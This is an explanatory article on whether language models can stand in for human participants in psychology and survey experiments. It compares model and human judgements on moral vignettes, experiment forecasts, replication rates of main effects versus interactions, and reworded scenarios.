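# Language models as simulated participants: explicit features, competing intuitions and divergence from human judgement

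## What a simulated participant is and what the claim says

A simulated participant is a language model prompted to answer an experiment's questions as a human participant would. Language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next. This training alone produces a base model, and later training (post-training) turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Psychologists, political scientists and market researchers now ask these assistants questions they would otherwise ask people, because a model replies within seconds and costs far less than a survey. Names for the resulting data include "silicon samples" and "synthetic respondents".

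Researchers disagree about how far these answers can stand in for human ones. Part of the early optimism came from average agreement, such as the 0.95 correlation between a model's moral ratings and people's that Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023. Several later studies suggest the claim at issue here, that models follow human judgement when a feature stated in the text settles the answer but diverge from it when people weigh competing considerations. Some studies fit this pattern badly. Testing the claim depends on exactly what a researcher asks the model and on how the scenarios differ.

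### How a simulated experiment runs

Most of the relevant experiments use vignettes, short written scenarios that participants read and then judge. An early method for simulating participants appears in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023), where some prompts were written as unfinished study records. One record asked "Ms. Olson" whether a sentence was grammatical and stopped before her answer, which the model then supplied. Changing the name simulated a different participant. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), researchers now commonly give the model a persona (background facts such as age, gender and education), show it one condition of the experiment and ask how this type of person would respond. A variant called the "digital twin" instead uses a real person's earlier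 survey answers or interview transcripts.

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, applied this procedure to a story about whistleblowing. An earlier team had given the story to two groups of people, one of 125 and one of 742. A physician, Dr Schmitt, bills a health insurer for services that nobody provided, and a colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. Wu and Dreher's prompt began by assigning the model a persona: a member of the public from Germany, of a specified age and gender, with no expertise in ethics. The vignette came next, in one of four versions: Bauer keeps silent, tells the hospital's compliance department, tells an outside regulator or goes to a national newspaper. Each simulated participant saw only one version, as each person had. The model then had to answer 12 questions about Bauer's motives and 16 about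 Bauer's moral character on a six-point scale, returning numbers without explanation.

Wu and Dreher sent this as a new query each time, with a newly drawn persona, until each of five models had given 200 usable replies for each version and each human group. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to 0.8 so that identical prompts could produce different replies. They then compared the models' average ratings with the human averages.

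Wu and Dreher point out that extra replies from a model are repeated samples from one system, so a larger simulated sample gives a more precise estimate of what the model tends to answer but doesn't show how people differ. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how much human variety repetition recovers. They built each persona from 31 facts about a real respondent to the European Social Survey, 21 of them about personal values, and asked GPT-5-mini 15 attitude questions three times per persona. The variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among real people that the persona facts leave unexplained.

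A model can be compared with human data in several ways, and it may pass one test and fail another. Hullman and colleagues list studies that check whether an effect points the same way in models and people, whether it has the same size, whether the model predicts individuals, and whether its answers spread as human answers do. Many studies also report an item-level correlation, which compares the average human and model ratings across scenarios. This correlation can make a model look more humanlike than it is. In Wu and Dreher's data, the average ratings of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, correlated at 0.92 with the human averages across the four versions of the story, but the model rated Bauer's character almost identically for staying silent (4.09) and for going to the newspaper (4.08).

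Small changes in wording change a model's output, so in any of these comparisons, a researcher who sees the results could keep rewording the prompt until the model reproduces the human finding. To guard against this, Aher and colleagues settled each prompt by checking whether the model returned usable answers, before they looked at any results.

### Whose answer the model gives

A researcher can prompt a model for its own judgement, for the answer one person would give, or for the distribution of answers across a population. These are different quantities, and studies of "agreement with humans" do not always measure the same one.

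*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) shows that a model's answers depend on which question it is asked. In its scenarios, someone witnesses a crime committed by a person who may be anyone from a stranger to a family member. Six models answered three questions about each scenario: whether reporting the crime is right, whether people report it, and whether "you" report it. When the question was about rightness, the median rate of "yes" exceeded 0.9 in every model. The rates predicted for people were much lower and fell as the relationship grew closer. The models' own decisions resembled their judgements of rightness more than their predictions about people. A researcher who asked only "do you report it?" could conclude that a model doesn't account for loyalty, even though its predictions about people do.

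Another difficulty is that a model asked for one person's answer may give a typical answer instead. Suchecki and Florès compared each simulated reply with the answer of the real respondent behind the persona and with an estimate of the average answer among people with that profile. Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies correlated at 0.59 with the average and at 0.28 with the individual's answer. The real respondents' answers correlated at only 0.44 with the average for their own profile, so the model's replies were more typical than most people's.

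To get a distribution of answers from a model, researchers can collect many single answers and count them, or ask the model to state the percentages. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) used both methods on the same survey questions. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural-science tasks for models, found that most general-purpose models came closer to the human distribution when they stated percentages than when researchers counted repeated answers. Researchers can also read off the probability a model assigns to each answer option before it replies, as Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) did in *Speak vs. Know* for three models on the World Values Survey. The option with the highest probability differed from the option with the highest stated percentage on 37% of questions. The probabilities were also far too concentrated. Their entropy, a measure of how evenly answers spread over the options,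 averaged between 0.17 and 0.51 depending on the model, compared with 0.766 for people and 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages.

This matters most where people disagree. If half of a population would excuse an act and the other half would condemn it, a model could state that split correctly and still give the same verdict every time it answers as a single person.

### Explicit features and competing intuitions

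In an invented case, a cashier steals from the till of the shop where she works, and participants rate how wrong this was from 1 to 7. The two versions of the case differ only in how much she takes, 20 euros or 2,000. The sum is an explicit feature, meaning a fact stated in the scenario whose relevance to the question is clear from the wording. Readers may disagree about how much worse the larger theft is, but they need no further information to see that it is worse.

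In another version of the case, she takes the same 2,000 euros to pay for an operation that her brother needs to survive. The shop owner has still lost the money, and she has still betrayed his trust, but most people also give weight to saving her brother's life. These are competing intuitions, meaning two or more considerations that pull a person's judgement of one case in different directions. A scenario built to produce them is a conflict item.

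A reader can sort a scenario by asking whether the wording shows which way each fact moves the answer, and then whether anything else in the scenario pushes seriously the other way. The brother's operation passes the first test because it clearly counts in the cashier's favour, but the wording doesn't show how heavily it weighs against the theft. A conflict item can therefore contain an explicit feature, and the claim about models concerns cases where such a feature settles the answer.

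Psychologists usually pair a conflict item with a control that differs as little as possible. *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks* describes the standard method for probability problems. In the conflict version, the intuitive answer goes against the stated numbers of, say, nurses and doctors in a group. The control swaps the numbers so that they support the intuitive answer, and changes nothing else. *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?* uses ten moral dilemmas in two variants each, one where the benefits of a harmful act arguably outweigh the harm and one where they do not. A suitable control for the cashier example would have her take the same 2,000 euros to send her brother on holiday.

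The text of a scenario does not show whether people actually feel a conflict. Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, defined high-conflict vignettes as those on which people both took a long time to decide and disagreed. Disagreement alone can mislead. In their data, two dilemmas, "Donation" and "Modified Lifeboat", each drew 67% "yes" answers, but decisions took an average of 7.6 seconds for one and 3.7 for the other. When people answer quickly but disagree, each of them may find the case easy. Ratings alone are not enough to distinguish such cases from those in which people feel a conflict.

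### Two accounts of what people do with a conflict

The best-known account is the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process model. As Rehren (2024) summarises it in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, quick, effortless processing tends to produce judgements about rights and duties, while slower, effortful processing tends to produce judgements based on costs and benefits. On this model, most people refuse to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will kill five because the fast response is strong and deliberation rarely overrides it. Most accept diverting the trolley with a switch because this provokes a weak fast response or none.

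On this account, a conflict ends when one process prevails. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* models the expected response time as the time needed to detect and resolve the conflict plus the time taken by the process that then delivers the answer. Conflict therefore adds a delay whichever process prevails. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* describes consistent evidence from reasoning tasks, where people are slower and less confident on conflict items even when they give the biased answer.

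On the rival account, people weigh the considerations against each other. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a theft similar to the cashier's, in which a forager with a sick brother could steal none, some or all of his neighbour's fish. The experiment used a war in which bombing civilians would end the fighting sooner and save soldiers. In the simplest version of the model, the rightness of an outcome is αc + (1 − α)s, where c is the number of civilians spared, s the number of soldiers saved and α the weight on civilian lives. With α at 0.75, the best choice switches from sparing every civilian to sparing none once each civilian death saves more than three soldiers. If each further life of one kind adds a little less rightness than the one before, the best choice can be a compromise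 that spares some civilians but not all. Of 1,745 participants, 71% chose such a compromise at least once. The fitted weight on civilians also varied with the story, from 0.61 when nobody had wanted the war to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered.

The two accounts predict different responses to the cashier who steals to save her brother. If one process must override the other, ratings should form two clusters, with some people condemning her and others excusing her, and both groups should be slow to answer. If people weigh the considerations against each other, many should give middling ratings that shift gradually as the sum rises or the illness becomes milder, and they should hesitate most when the considerations are nearly balanced. *Evaluating Risk and Benefit Sensitivity for Cognitive Treatments* reports a result of the second kind, in which people who opted for an experimental treatment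 did so faster as its chance of success rose. Both patterns could produce an average rating of 4, so a model that matches the average may match neither pattern. A forced yes-or-no question also hides the difference, because people who weigh the same considerations differently will split into two groups as well.

The evidence somewhat favours weighing, at least for compromise judgements. Rehren pooled 68 studies (14,003 participants) that encouraged or hampered slow thinking, for instance through time pressure or a memory task, and found a shift in the direction Greene's model predicts, but it was not statistically significant. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* reports response times that the model does not obviously explain, such as especially slow refusals to act in dilemmas that involve no personal violence. Greene has answered Guzmán and colleagues that his account does not rule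 out compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) respond in *Reply to Greene* that it still cannot explain why most people who compromised never contradicted themselves across 21 versions of the dilemma. This result is strong, but it comes from a single war story and from the team that proposed the weighing account.

### Forms of divergence

A model can depart from human judgement in several ways, and Wu and Dreher's whistleblower case shows most of them. A model can miss an effect that people show. Disclosing the fraud, rather than keeping silent, raised people's ratings of Bauer's hostile motives by 0.66 points on the six-point scale, while the five models' ratings changed only slightly, some up and some down. A model can also exaggerate an effect. Disclosure raised human ratings of Bauer's character by 1.23 points and GPT-4o's by 2.27. At the extreme, a model can show an effect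 that people don't. Disclosure left human ratings of Bauer's wish to help others unchanged but raised every model's ratings, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points.

An effect can also go in opposite directions in models and people. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added positive or negative emotion to everyday situations and reports such a reversal for negative emotion. The human raters seem to have treated negative emotion as an extenuating circumstance rather than a mark against the act. Only four people did the rating, so the study is more useful as an illustration of this kind of divergence than as evidence that it occurs.

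Simulated participants' answers can also vary too little. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave Bauer the same score for dutiful motives in every reply when Bauer reported the fraud to the hospital or the regulator. Aher and colleagues found an early case of this with factual questions, where most participants simulated with some newer models gave the exact melting point of aluminium.

Divergence is hardest to see when a model reaches the same answer as people from different considerations. Wu and Dreher's models broadly reproduced the human ranking of Bauer's character across the four versions, but portrayed the whistleblower as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. Matching verdicts can therefore accompany different views of the person judged, although the data can't establish how people or models reached their verdicts, because motives and character came from the same set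 of ratings.

These forms of divergence do not bear equally on the claim. A model that ignored the cashier's brother would fit the claim, but one that wildly exaggerated the difference between 20 and 2,000 euros would count against it, because that pair involves no competing intuitions. Models also give too narrow a spread of answers in ordinary attitude surveys, so finding the same narrowness on a conflict item is weak evidence about the effect of conflict.

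### Explicitness, familiarity and conflict

Explicitness, familiarity of wording and conflict are separate properties of a scenario, but studies often vary them together. The footbridge dilemma contains a sharp conflict, but its text is also widespread online, so a model may reproduce the usual verdict from memory. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) cites a non-moral example. Models, like people, scored at ceiling on a test of whether someone understands that another person holds a false belief, but the models struggled when researchers made small changes to the scenarios. Such a failure need not involve explicitness or moral conflict.

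Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, come closer to separating explicitness from conflict. They started with ambiguous dilemmas and added to each a stated benefit of breaking a moral rule ("to prevent greater loss of life"), a vivid description of suffering, or a closer relationship, so that strangers became "your family". Most models' judgements shifted most in response to the stated benefit, while people's shifted most when the relationship changed. Conflict was present throughout, so its presence or absence cannot explain the difference. Whether the feature appears in the text cannot explain it either, because "your family" is also written there. The difference lies in how much the reader has to supply, since the stated benefit includes the reason for breaking the rule, whereas the pull of family depends on what people already feel they owe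 their relatives.

A cleaner test would vary the sum the cashier steals and her motive independently. The average change in ratings when the sum rises is the main effect of the sum. The two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the level of the other, for example if the sum matters less when she steals to pay for an operation that could save her brother's life. The claim predicts that models will reproduce the effect of the sum when she steals for a holiday, and that the gap between model and human ratings will be wider when she steals for the operation, even though both motives are stated equally plainly and in equally unfamiliar words.

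## Average agreement across many scenarios and experiments

The case for simulated participants rests mainly on evidence that a model's answers often closely resemble people's on average, over hundreds of scenarios or dozens of experiments. Dillion and colleagues found a 0.95 correlation with human judgements when text-davinci-003, an OpenAI GPT-3.5 model, judged 464 moral scenarios. That model is now several generations old, but researchers still use the same statistic, which can stay high even when a model's answers on the conflict items are the opposite of people's.

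### Reversed judgements behind a high correlation

Suppose people rate ten scenarios from -4 (very wrong) to 4 (very right). Eight are ordinary cases, with average ratings of -4, -3, -2, -1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The other two are conflict items, with averages of -1 and 1. A model matches these averages exactly on the ordinary cases but swaps them on the conflict items, so it rates the act people consider mildly wrong as mildly right, and vice versa.

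Because both sets of ratings average zero and contain the same ten numbers, the correlation is the sum of the products (each human rating times the matching model rating) divided by the sum of the squared human ratings. The ordinary cases add 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 60 to each sum. The two conflict items add 2 to the sum of squares but subtract 2 from the sum of products, since each of their products is -1. The correlation is 58/62, or 0.935.

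The two errors lower the correlation only slightly because the conflict items lie near the middle of the scale. Many real conflict items lie there too, since opposing considerations can cancel out in one person's judgement and disagreement between people pulls the average towards the centre. Extreme scenarios affect the correlation most. Without the four most extreme ones (-4, -3, 3 and 4), it would fall to 8/12, or 0.67, although the model would have made the same mistakes. The correlation also doesn't depend on the scale of the model's ratings, so halving them all would leave it at 0.935.

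A correlation of 0.95 is compatible with good agreement throughout, but also with text-davinci-003 giving judgements that were the opposite of people's on the conflict items. A researcher can only tell which by looking at those items separately. Some of the scenarios may also have been in the model's training text, and other researchers have since tested this possibility by rewording the scenarios.

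### Forecasting the results of experiments

Experiments are a harder test than varied moral scenarios because both groups answer the same question after reading different material. A model that had learned only that murder is worse than rudeness could do well on the scenarios, but it could not predict which of two health messages would persuade more people.

The strongest current evidence of this kind appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 experimental effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, meaning they recorded their plans in advance. Ashokkumar's team gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the material from one condition and the survey question, and asked it to estimate how that person would respond. They then compared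 the simulated responses across conditions to predict each treatment's effect.

The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues on a slightly different version of the archive, reported a correlation of 0.85. In the *Nature* paper, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of a group of people. Memorization alone can't explain the results, because the correlation remained high for experiments that had not been published or posted by the end of GPT-4's training data. This check is harder to run on newer models, because fewer existing experiments postdate their training data.

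GPT-4 was better at ranking treatments than at estimating how much difference they would make. Its predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones, as the economist Steve Bickley stresses in a commentary on the study. A researcher could reasonably use such predictions to decide which of ten messages to test first, but not to decide whether the best message is worth the cost of a campaign. The correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies (very large experiments that compare many treatments at once), though GPT-4 did about as well as pooled expert forecasters. In the main archive, combining GPT-4's predictions with people's produced more accurate forecasts than either alone.

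Language models matched human moral ratings before they could predict experimental effects well. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked models to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the actual effects at 0.89, slightly above the 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5 was 0.07. A model from the same family as GPT-3.5 had produced the 0.95 correlation with human moral ratings, so that figure was a poor guide to how well such models could predict the effect of an experimental change.

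Human forecasters also make GPT-4's main error, overestimating treatment effects. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found this on average across forecasts for 100 research projects, although the average forecast still predicted the actual effect well. GPT-4's doubled effects may therefore be closer to what people expect to happen in an experiment than to what participants do.

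Models sometimes underestimate effects instead. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes an analysis of thousands of tests in which readers saw different headlines for the same news story. GPT-4o-mini predicted how often a typical user would click on each headline, and the differences between its predictions were only 39% as large as the human effect. Halving the model's effects, as the survey experiments would suggest, would have given an estimate of about a fifth of the true effect.

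These forecasting studies are good evidence that models can predict average responses to a change in a text. They are less informative about competing intuitions, because an overall correlation combines treatments that push everyone the same way with treatments that set one consideration against another. A study that counts main effects and interactions separately comes closer to distinguishing the two kinds of treatment.

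### Main effects, interactions and conflict

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 psychological experiments from leading social science journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. They did much worse on studies of socially sensitive topics such as race, gender and ethics.

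*Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025) reports a main effect that ought to be easy for a model to reproduce. Participants read one-paragraph descriptions of people solving complex problems. One person "follows their intuition" and spends little time or effort, while another "reflects deeply" and spends a lot of both. Some descriptions also gave the person's past accuracy, as either very high or very low. Participants rated on scales from 0 to 10 how good each person was at reasoning, how smart they were and how far they would follow the person's advice. They preferred the deliberator, even when both people had the same record of accuracy. ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4, each queried 240 separate times, showed the same preference.

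The descriptions explicitly state the features that matter here, the style of thinking and the accuracy. Each query covered all the descriptions, so the model could compare them. People still preferred deliberation under time pressure and a simultaneous memory task, which suggests that they did not have to overcome a contrary intuition. The result fits the claim that models agree with people when stated features determine the answer. The study contains little real conflict between intuitions, so it can't show what happens in other cases.

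When considerations conflict, they often interact, meaning that one changes how much another matters. Suppose the first two rows below show people's average ratings, from 1 to 7, of how wrong it is for the cashier to steal from the till. The sum she steals matters less when she needs the money for her brother's operation. The last two rows show a model that accounts for both the sum and the motive but gives the sum the same weight whatever the motive.

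| Who rates, and why she steals | 20 euros | 2,000 euros | Effect of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, holiday | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| People, operation | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Model, holiday | 4.25 | 5.75 | 1.5 |
| Model, operation | 2.75 | 4.25 | 1.5 |

The model reproduces both main effects exactly, with the larger sum raising ratings by 1.5 points on average and the operation lowering them by 1.5, as in people. Its rating of each of the four versions is within a quarter of a point of the human rating, and the correlation across versions is 0.97. But in people the effect of the larger sum also differs by 1 point depending on whether the operation is present, and the model doesn't show this interaction at all.

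Interactions and conflict do not always go together, however. In the simplest version of the weighing formula that Guzmán and colleagues fitted to their war dilemma, the two considerations add up, so people can feel a sharp conflict and still show no interaction. Many interactions also involve no conflict. For example, a discount may matter more to shoppers with low incomes without anyone feeling torn about it. The gap that Cui and colleagues found covers interactions of every kind in psychology and management, so it is at best indirect evidence about competing intuitions.

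### Why interactions are harder to detect

We should also expect the gap for a purely statistical reason. Suppose n people read each of the four versions of the cashier's case, and their ratings within each version have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of σ. The main effect of the sum compares one half of the participants with the other. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate typically varies by chance, is σ/√n. The interaction is the difference between two differences, each based on only half the participants, and its standard error is 2σ/√n.

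The estimate of the interaction is therefore twice as noisy as that of the main effect. If the interaction is also half as large, researchers need 16 times as many participants to detect it as reliably. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect at the usual 5% threshold has only about an 11% chance of detecting that interaction. Hullman and colleagues count interactions among the effects that can require prohibitively large human samples.

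Researchers can generate thousands of simulated replies, so most of the noise is in the human data. Published interactions are less reliable targets than published main effects. Some are flukes, and others are real but overestimated, because small studies mostly reach significance when chance inflates the estimate. Even a perfect simulation of human participants would therefore reproduce a smaller share of published interactions than of published main effects.

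A second large replication found a wider gap between main effects and interactions. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas*, Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024) tested 133 published findings about the effects of media. According to *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review of such replications, they simulated more than 19,000 personas with Claude 3.5 and reproduced 76% of main effects, 27% of interactions and 68% of all effects. These percentages imply that only about 22 of the 133 effects were interactions, and that the model reproduced about six of them. With so few cases, the true rate for interactions could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 48%, so the result barely conflicts with the 46% to 63% in the larger study. The review attributes the low figure partly to broader problems in behavioural science and partly to the model.

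When the original study had found no effect, the models tested by Cui and colleagues still produced a statistically significant one 68% to 83% of the time. Significance alone therefore means little in simulated data, and the direction of the effect is more informative. If the models produced significant effects at that rate but in random directions, they would match the direction of a published effect about 34% to 42% of the time. Their replication rate for main effects, 73% to 81%, is far above this, but their rate for interactions, 46% to 63%, is much closer to it. This comparison is rough, since it assumes that a successful replication meant a significant effect in the original direction and that false effects are equally common for main effects and interactions. It does suggest that the models' success with interactions was more modest than the replication rate alone makes it seem.

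Another weakness of replication rates is that published findings are an imperfect record of how people behave. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a large project that repeated studies in fields including economics, education and political science. If only half of the findings in a set are true of people, a model that reproduces three quarters of them must be showing some effects that people do not. The experiments that Cui and colleagues chose may have been more likely to replicate than average, but a very high replication rate would be as much a reason for suspicion as for confidence.

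In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) gave GPT-3.5 an experiment on child custody in which participants choose between an average parent and one with very good and very bad qualities. The original study found that people were more likely to pick the extreme parent both when asked whom to award custody and when asked whom to deny it. Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 psychology studies with large samples, had more participants than the original study and found a small effect in the opposite direction. GPT-3.5 reproduced the original finding, but with an effect about six times as large.

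### Exaggerated effects and near-uniform answers

The effects that the models did reproduce were also too large. Cui and colleagues measured effect sizes as Fisher z values, a rescaled form of the correlation between the condition participants saw and their answers. The models' values were about two to three times the human ones. If the correlation in people is 0.2, the model's would be between 0.38 and 0.54, so a weak influence on judgement would appear fairly strong.

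An effect can look larger because the two groups' averages are further apart or because the answers within each group vary less. Most common measures of effect size combine the two. Cohen's d, for example, is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If one group of people rates an act one point worse than another group does, and the standard deviation is 2, d is 0.5. If a model shows the same one-point difference but its answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, d is 5. Someone who compared only the values of d would think the model was ten times as sensitive to the change, although its average judgement moved by the same amount as people's.

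Park and colleagues documented an extreme case of this narrowness. They gave 14 of the Many Labs 2 studies to text-davinci-003, the model Dillion and colleagues had used, and collected about 1,000 replies for each study. They used the default temperature of 1.0 and expected the answers to vary, but in six of the studies the replies to a central question were too uniform for the planned analysis. They call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answers questions of opinion or preference as though they had one right answer. They applied the term wherever at least 99% of replies were the same.

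In one of the six studies, the model had to give its political orientation before answering questions about moral values. It described itself as maximally conservative in 1,026 of 1,030 replies and as moderate in the other four, so there were no liberals to compare with the conservatives. In another study, the model chose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star, with both prizes either certain or 1% likely. It chose the kiss in all 1,040 replies, whatever the odds.

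The model reproduced three of the original findings in the eight studies that Park and colleagues could analyse. It also reproduced three of the Many Labs 2 findings, though not the same three. Human participants in Many Labs 2 reproduced only four of the eight original findings, one more than the model. The model's effect sizes differed much more from the human ones. People tend to judge a relatively expensive item from a cheap category to be a more generous gift than a relatively cheap item from an expensive category, even when the second costs more. This effect had a d of 0.78 in Many Labs 2 and 9.25 in the model. In another scenario, students think a teacher is more likely to call on them if they have come to class unprepared. The human effect was small, at 0.18, while the model showed a very large effect in the opposite direction, at -2.49.

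Low variation can thus distort an experiment in two ways. If the model gives the same answer in both conditions, as it did with the kiss, a real human effect disappears. If it gives one answer almost every time in the first condition and a slightly different one almost every time in the second, the effect becomes very large. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) warns of both problems and therefore also tests whether a different temperature makes effects easier to detect in 14 of the Many Labs 2 studies.

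The narrow spread of the models' answers also helps explain why the study by Cui and colleagues found so many effects in models where people had shown none. If two groups of 100 differ by only 0.1 points in their average rating and the standard deviation is 1.5, the difference is about half its standard error and isn't significant. A standard deviation of 0.3 would make the same difference significant, at more than twice its standard error. Cui and colleagues say the models' less noisy data might reveal real effects that the human studies missed, but they also see a risk of overestimation. Overestimation seems the likelier general explanation, since almost any change of wording shifts a model's output a little, and a test on such uniform data will detect the shift whether or not people would respond to the change.

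Reduced variation only partly explains the exaggerated effects. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight vignette studies with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b. Agreement with people varied between studies, and GPT-4 was clearly the closest overall. Even where a model's answers correlated highly with people's, the models tended to exaggerate effects that people show, and Almeida and colleagues attribute this only "in part" to reduced variance. They had already raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.2 to increase variation, after finding in preliminary tests that its answers hardly varied at the default setting. In Wu and Dreher's whistleblower study, GPT-4o exaggerated the shift in average ratings itself.

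These cases were all moral or legal, and Almeida and colleagues chose them for their importance and their ability to separate rival explanations. They didn't sample systematically, so the study can't establish how common exaggeration is. It does count against a simple version of the claim, that models respond too weakly to the intuitions moral psychologists study. In several of these experiments, the models showed a larger effect than people did, in the same direction.

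The distinction between explicit features and competing intuitions does not predict uniform answers very well either. The six studies that Park and colleagues could not analyse include a trolley dilemma and a well-known experiment in which people judge a harmful side effect more intentional than a helpful one. Both fit the idea that models capture human judgement less well when intuitions compete. But the six also include the political question, which involves no dilemma, and the choice between $50 and a kiss, which is a matter of taste.

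Newer models still misrepresent the distribution of human answers. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments about business operations. The larger models did well at reproducing the hypothesis-test results, and Qwen-72B succeeded on seven of the nine, but the models missed the distributions of human answers. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that synthetic survey respondents made some answers look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. Models reproduce more of the human spread with some prompts, such as those that ask for percentages.

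The Pew results also limit how far success at forecasting experiments carries over to other uses. In the companion article, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports that synthetic surveys built from digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Ashokkumar and colleagues found GPT-4 broadly accurate across groups, and somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. The two findings about Republicans are compatible because a survey measures how many people in a group hold an opinion, while an experiment measures how much a treatment changes their answers. If a model overstates a group's support for a policy by ten points in both conditions, subtracting one condition from the other cancels the error, and the predicted effect can still be exactly right.

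## Tests with reworded and newly written scenarios

The 464 moral scenarios behind the 0.95 correlation came from published psychology studies, so memorised test material could explain the agreement even if the model cannot judge new cases. When researchers use the original wording, a model that has only learned which verdict goes with each sentence will give the same ratings as one that works out how people would react to the scenario.

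A small edit that changes a scenario's meaning can help show whether a model responds to the meaning or the wording. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed one letter in a scenario where someone cuts off a local elder's beard, so that "to shame him" became "to shave him". On a scale from -4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), the average human rating rose from -2.94 to 0.48. The average rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, went from -3.90 to -3.82.

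### Thirty reworded scenarios

Schröder and colleagues edited 30 of the 464 scenarios in this way. They expected the models to miss many of the changes because language models are trained on sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words). A model's behaviour should therefore carry over to similar sequences, but they see no guarantee that it carries over to similar meanings.

In the 2025 version of the study, 374 people in the United States rated either the original scenarios or the edited ones. Four models rated both sets ten times: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained further on human answers from psychology experiments. The models received the same instructions as the people, including a warning that strange wording was not a mistake, along with some example scenarios with ratings.

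| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Correlation between own original and reworded ratings | Average change per scenario (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

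The 30 original scenarios include no borderline cases, so a rater can correlate highly with people without making fine distinctions. The average human rating closest to the midpoint is -1.96, for whipping a pony that broke loose from its pen. A rater that gave every good act a 4 and every bad act a -4 would correlate with people at 0.99, as three of the models did. If the same rater ignored every edit, it would still correlate at 0.52 with people's ratings of the new versions, so GPT-4o-mini's 0.53 doesn't show that it partly understood the edits. Its average rating never crossed the midpoint when the wording changed, whereas people's did for eight of the 30 scenarios.

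Llama and Centaur were more responsive, but their ratings still changed only a little over half as much as people's. After Schröder and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, the correlation between original and reworded ratings was not significantly higher for these models than for people. With only 30 scenarios, that test could easily miss a real difference. A second test did find a difference. For each model, separate regression lines for the model and for people predicted the reworded ratings from the original ones significantly better than a shared line did.

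The edits that affected ratings also varied by model. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini both changed their ratings little, but the changes came on different scenarios. If a researcher had used only one of them, their conclusions about particular cases would have depended on which one they used.

In 2025, Schröder and colleagues concluded that language models do not simulate human psychology and advised psychologists not to use them as participants. Their October 2026 revision has a new title and a milder abstract and introduction. The milder case is easier to defend because the results for Llama and Centaur were mixed, and testing four models can't show what language models in general can do.

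### A changed word or a competing intuition

In one edited scenario, someone works on a campaign to release "rightfully" rather than "wrongfully" convicted prisoners. The edit lowered the average human rating from 2.60 to -1.35, but GPT-4o-mini's rating barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.81. The prisoners' guilt is an explicit feature, so a model that reliably followed such features should have lowered its rating too. The result is evidence against the claim that models follow explicit features, at least for GPT-4o-mini and for text that closely resembles a familiar sentence.

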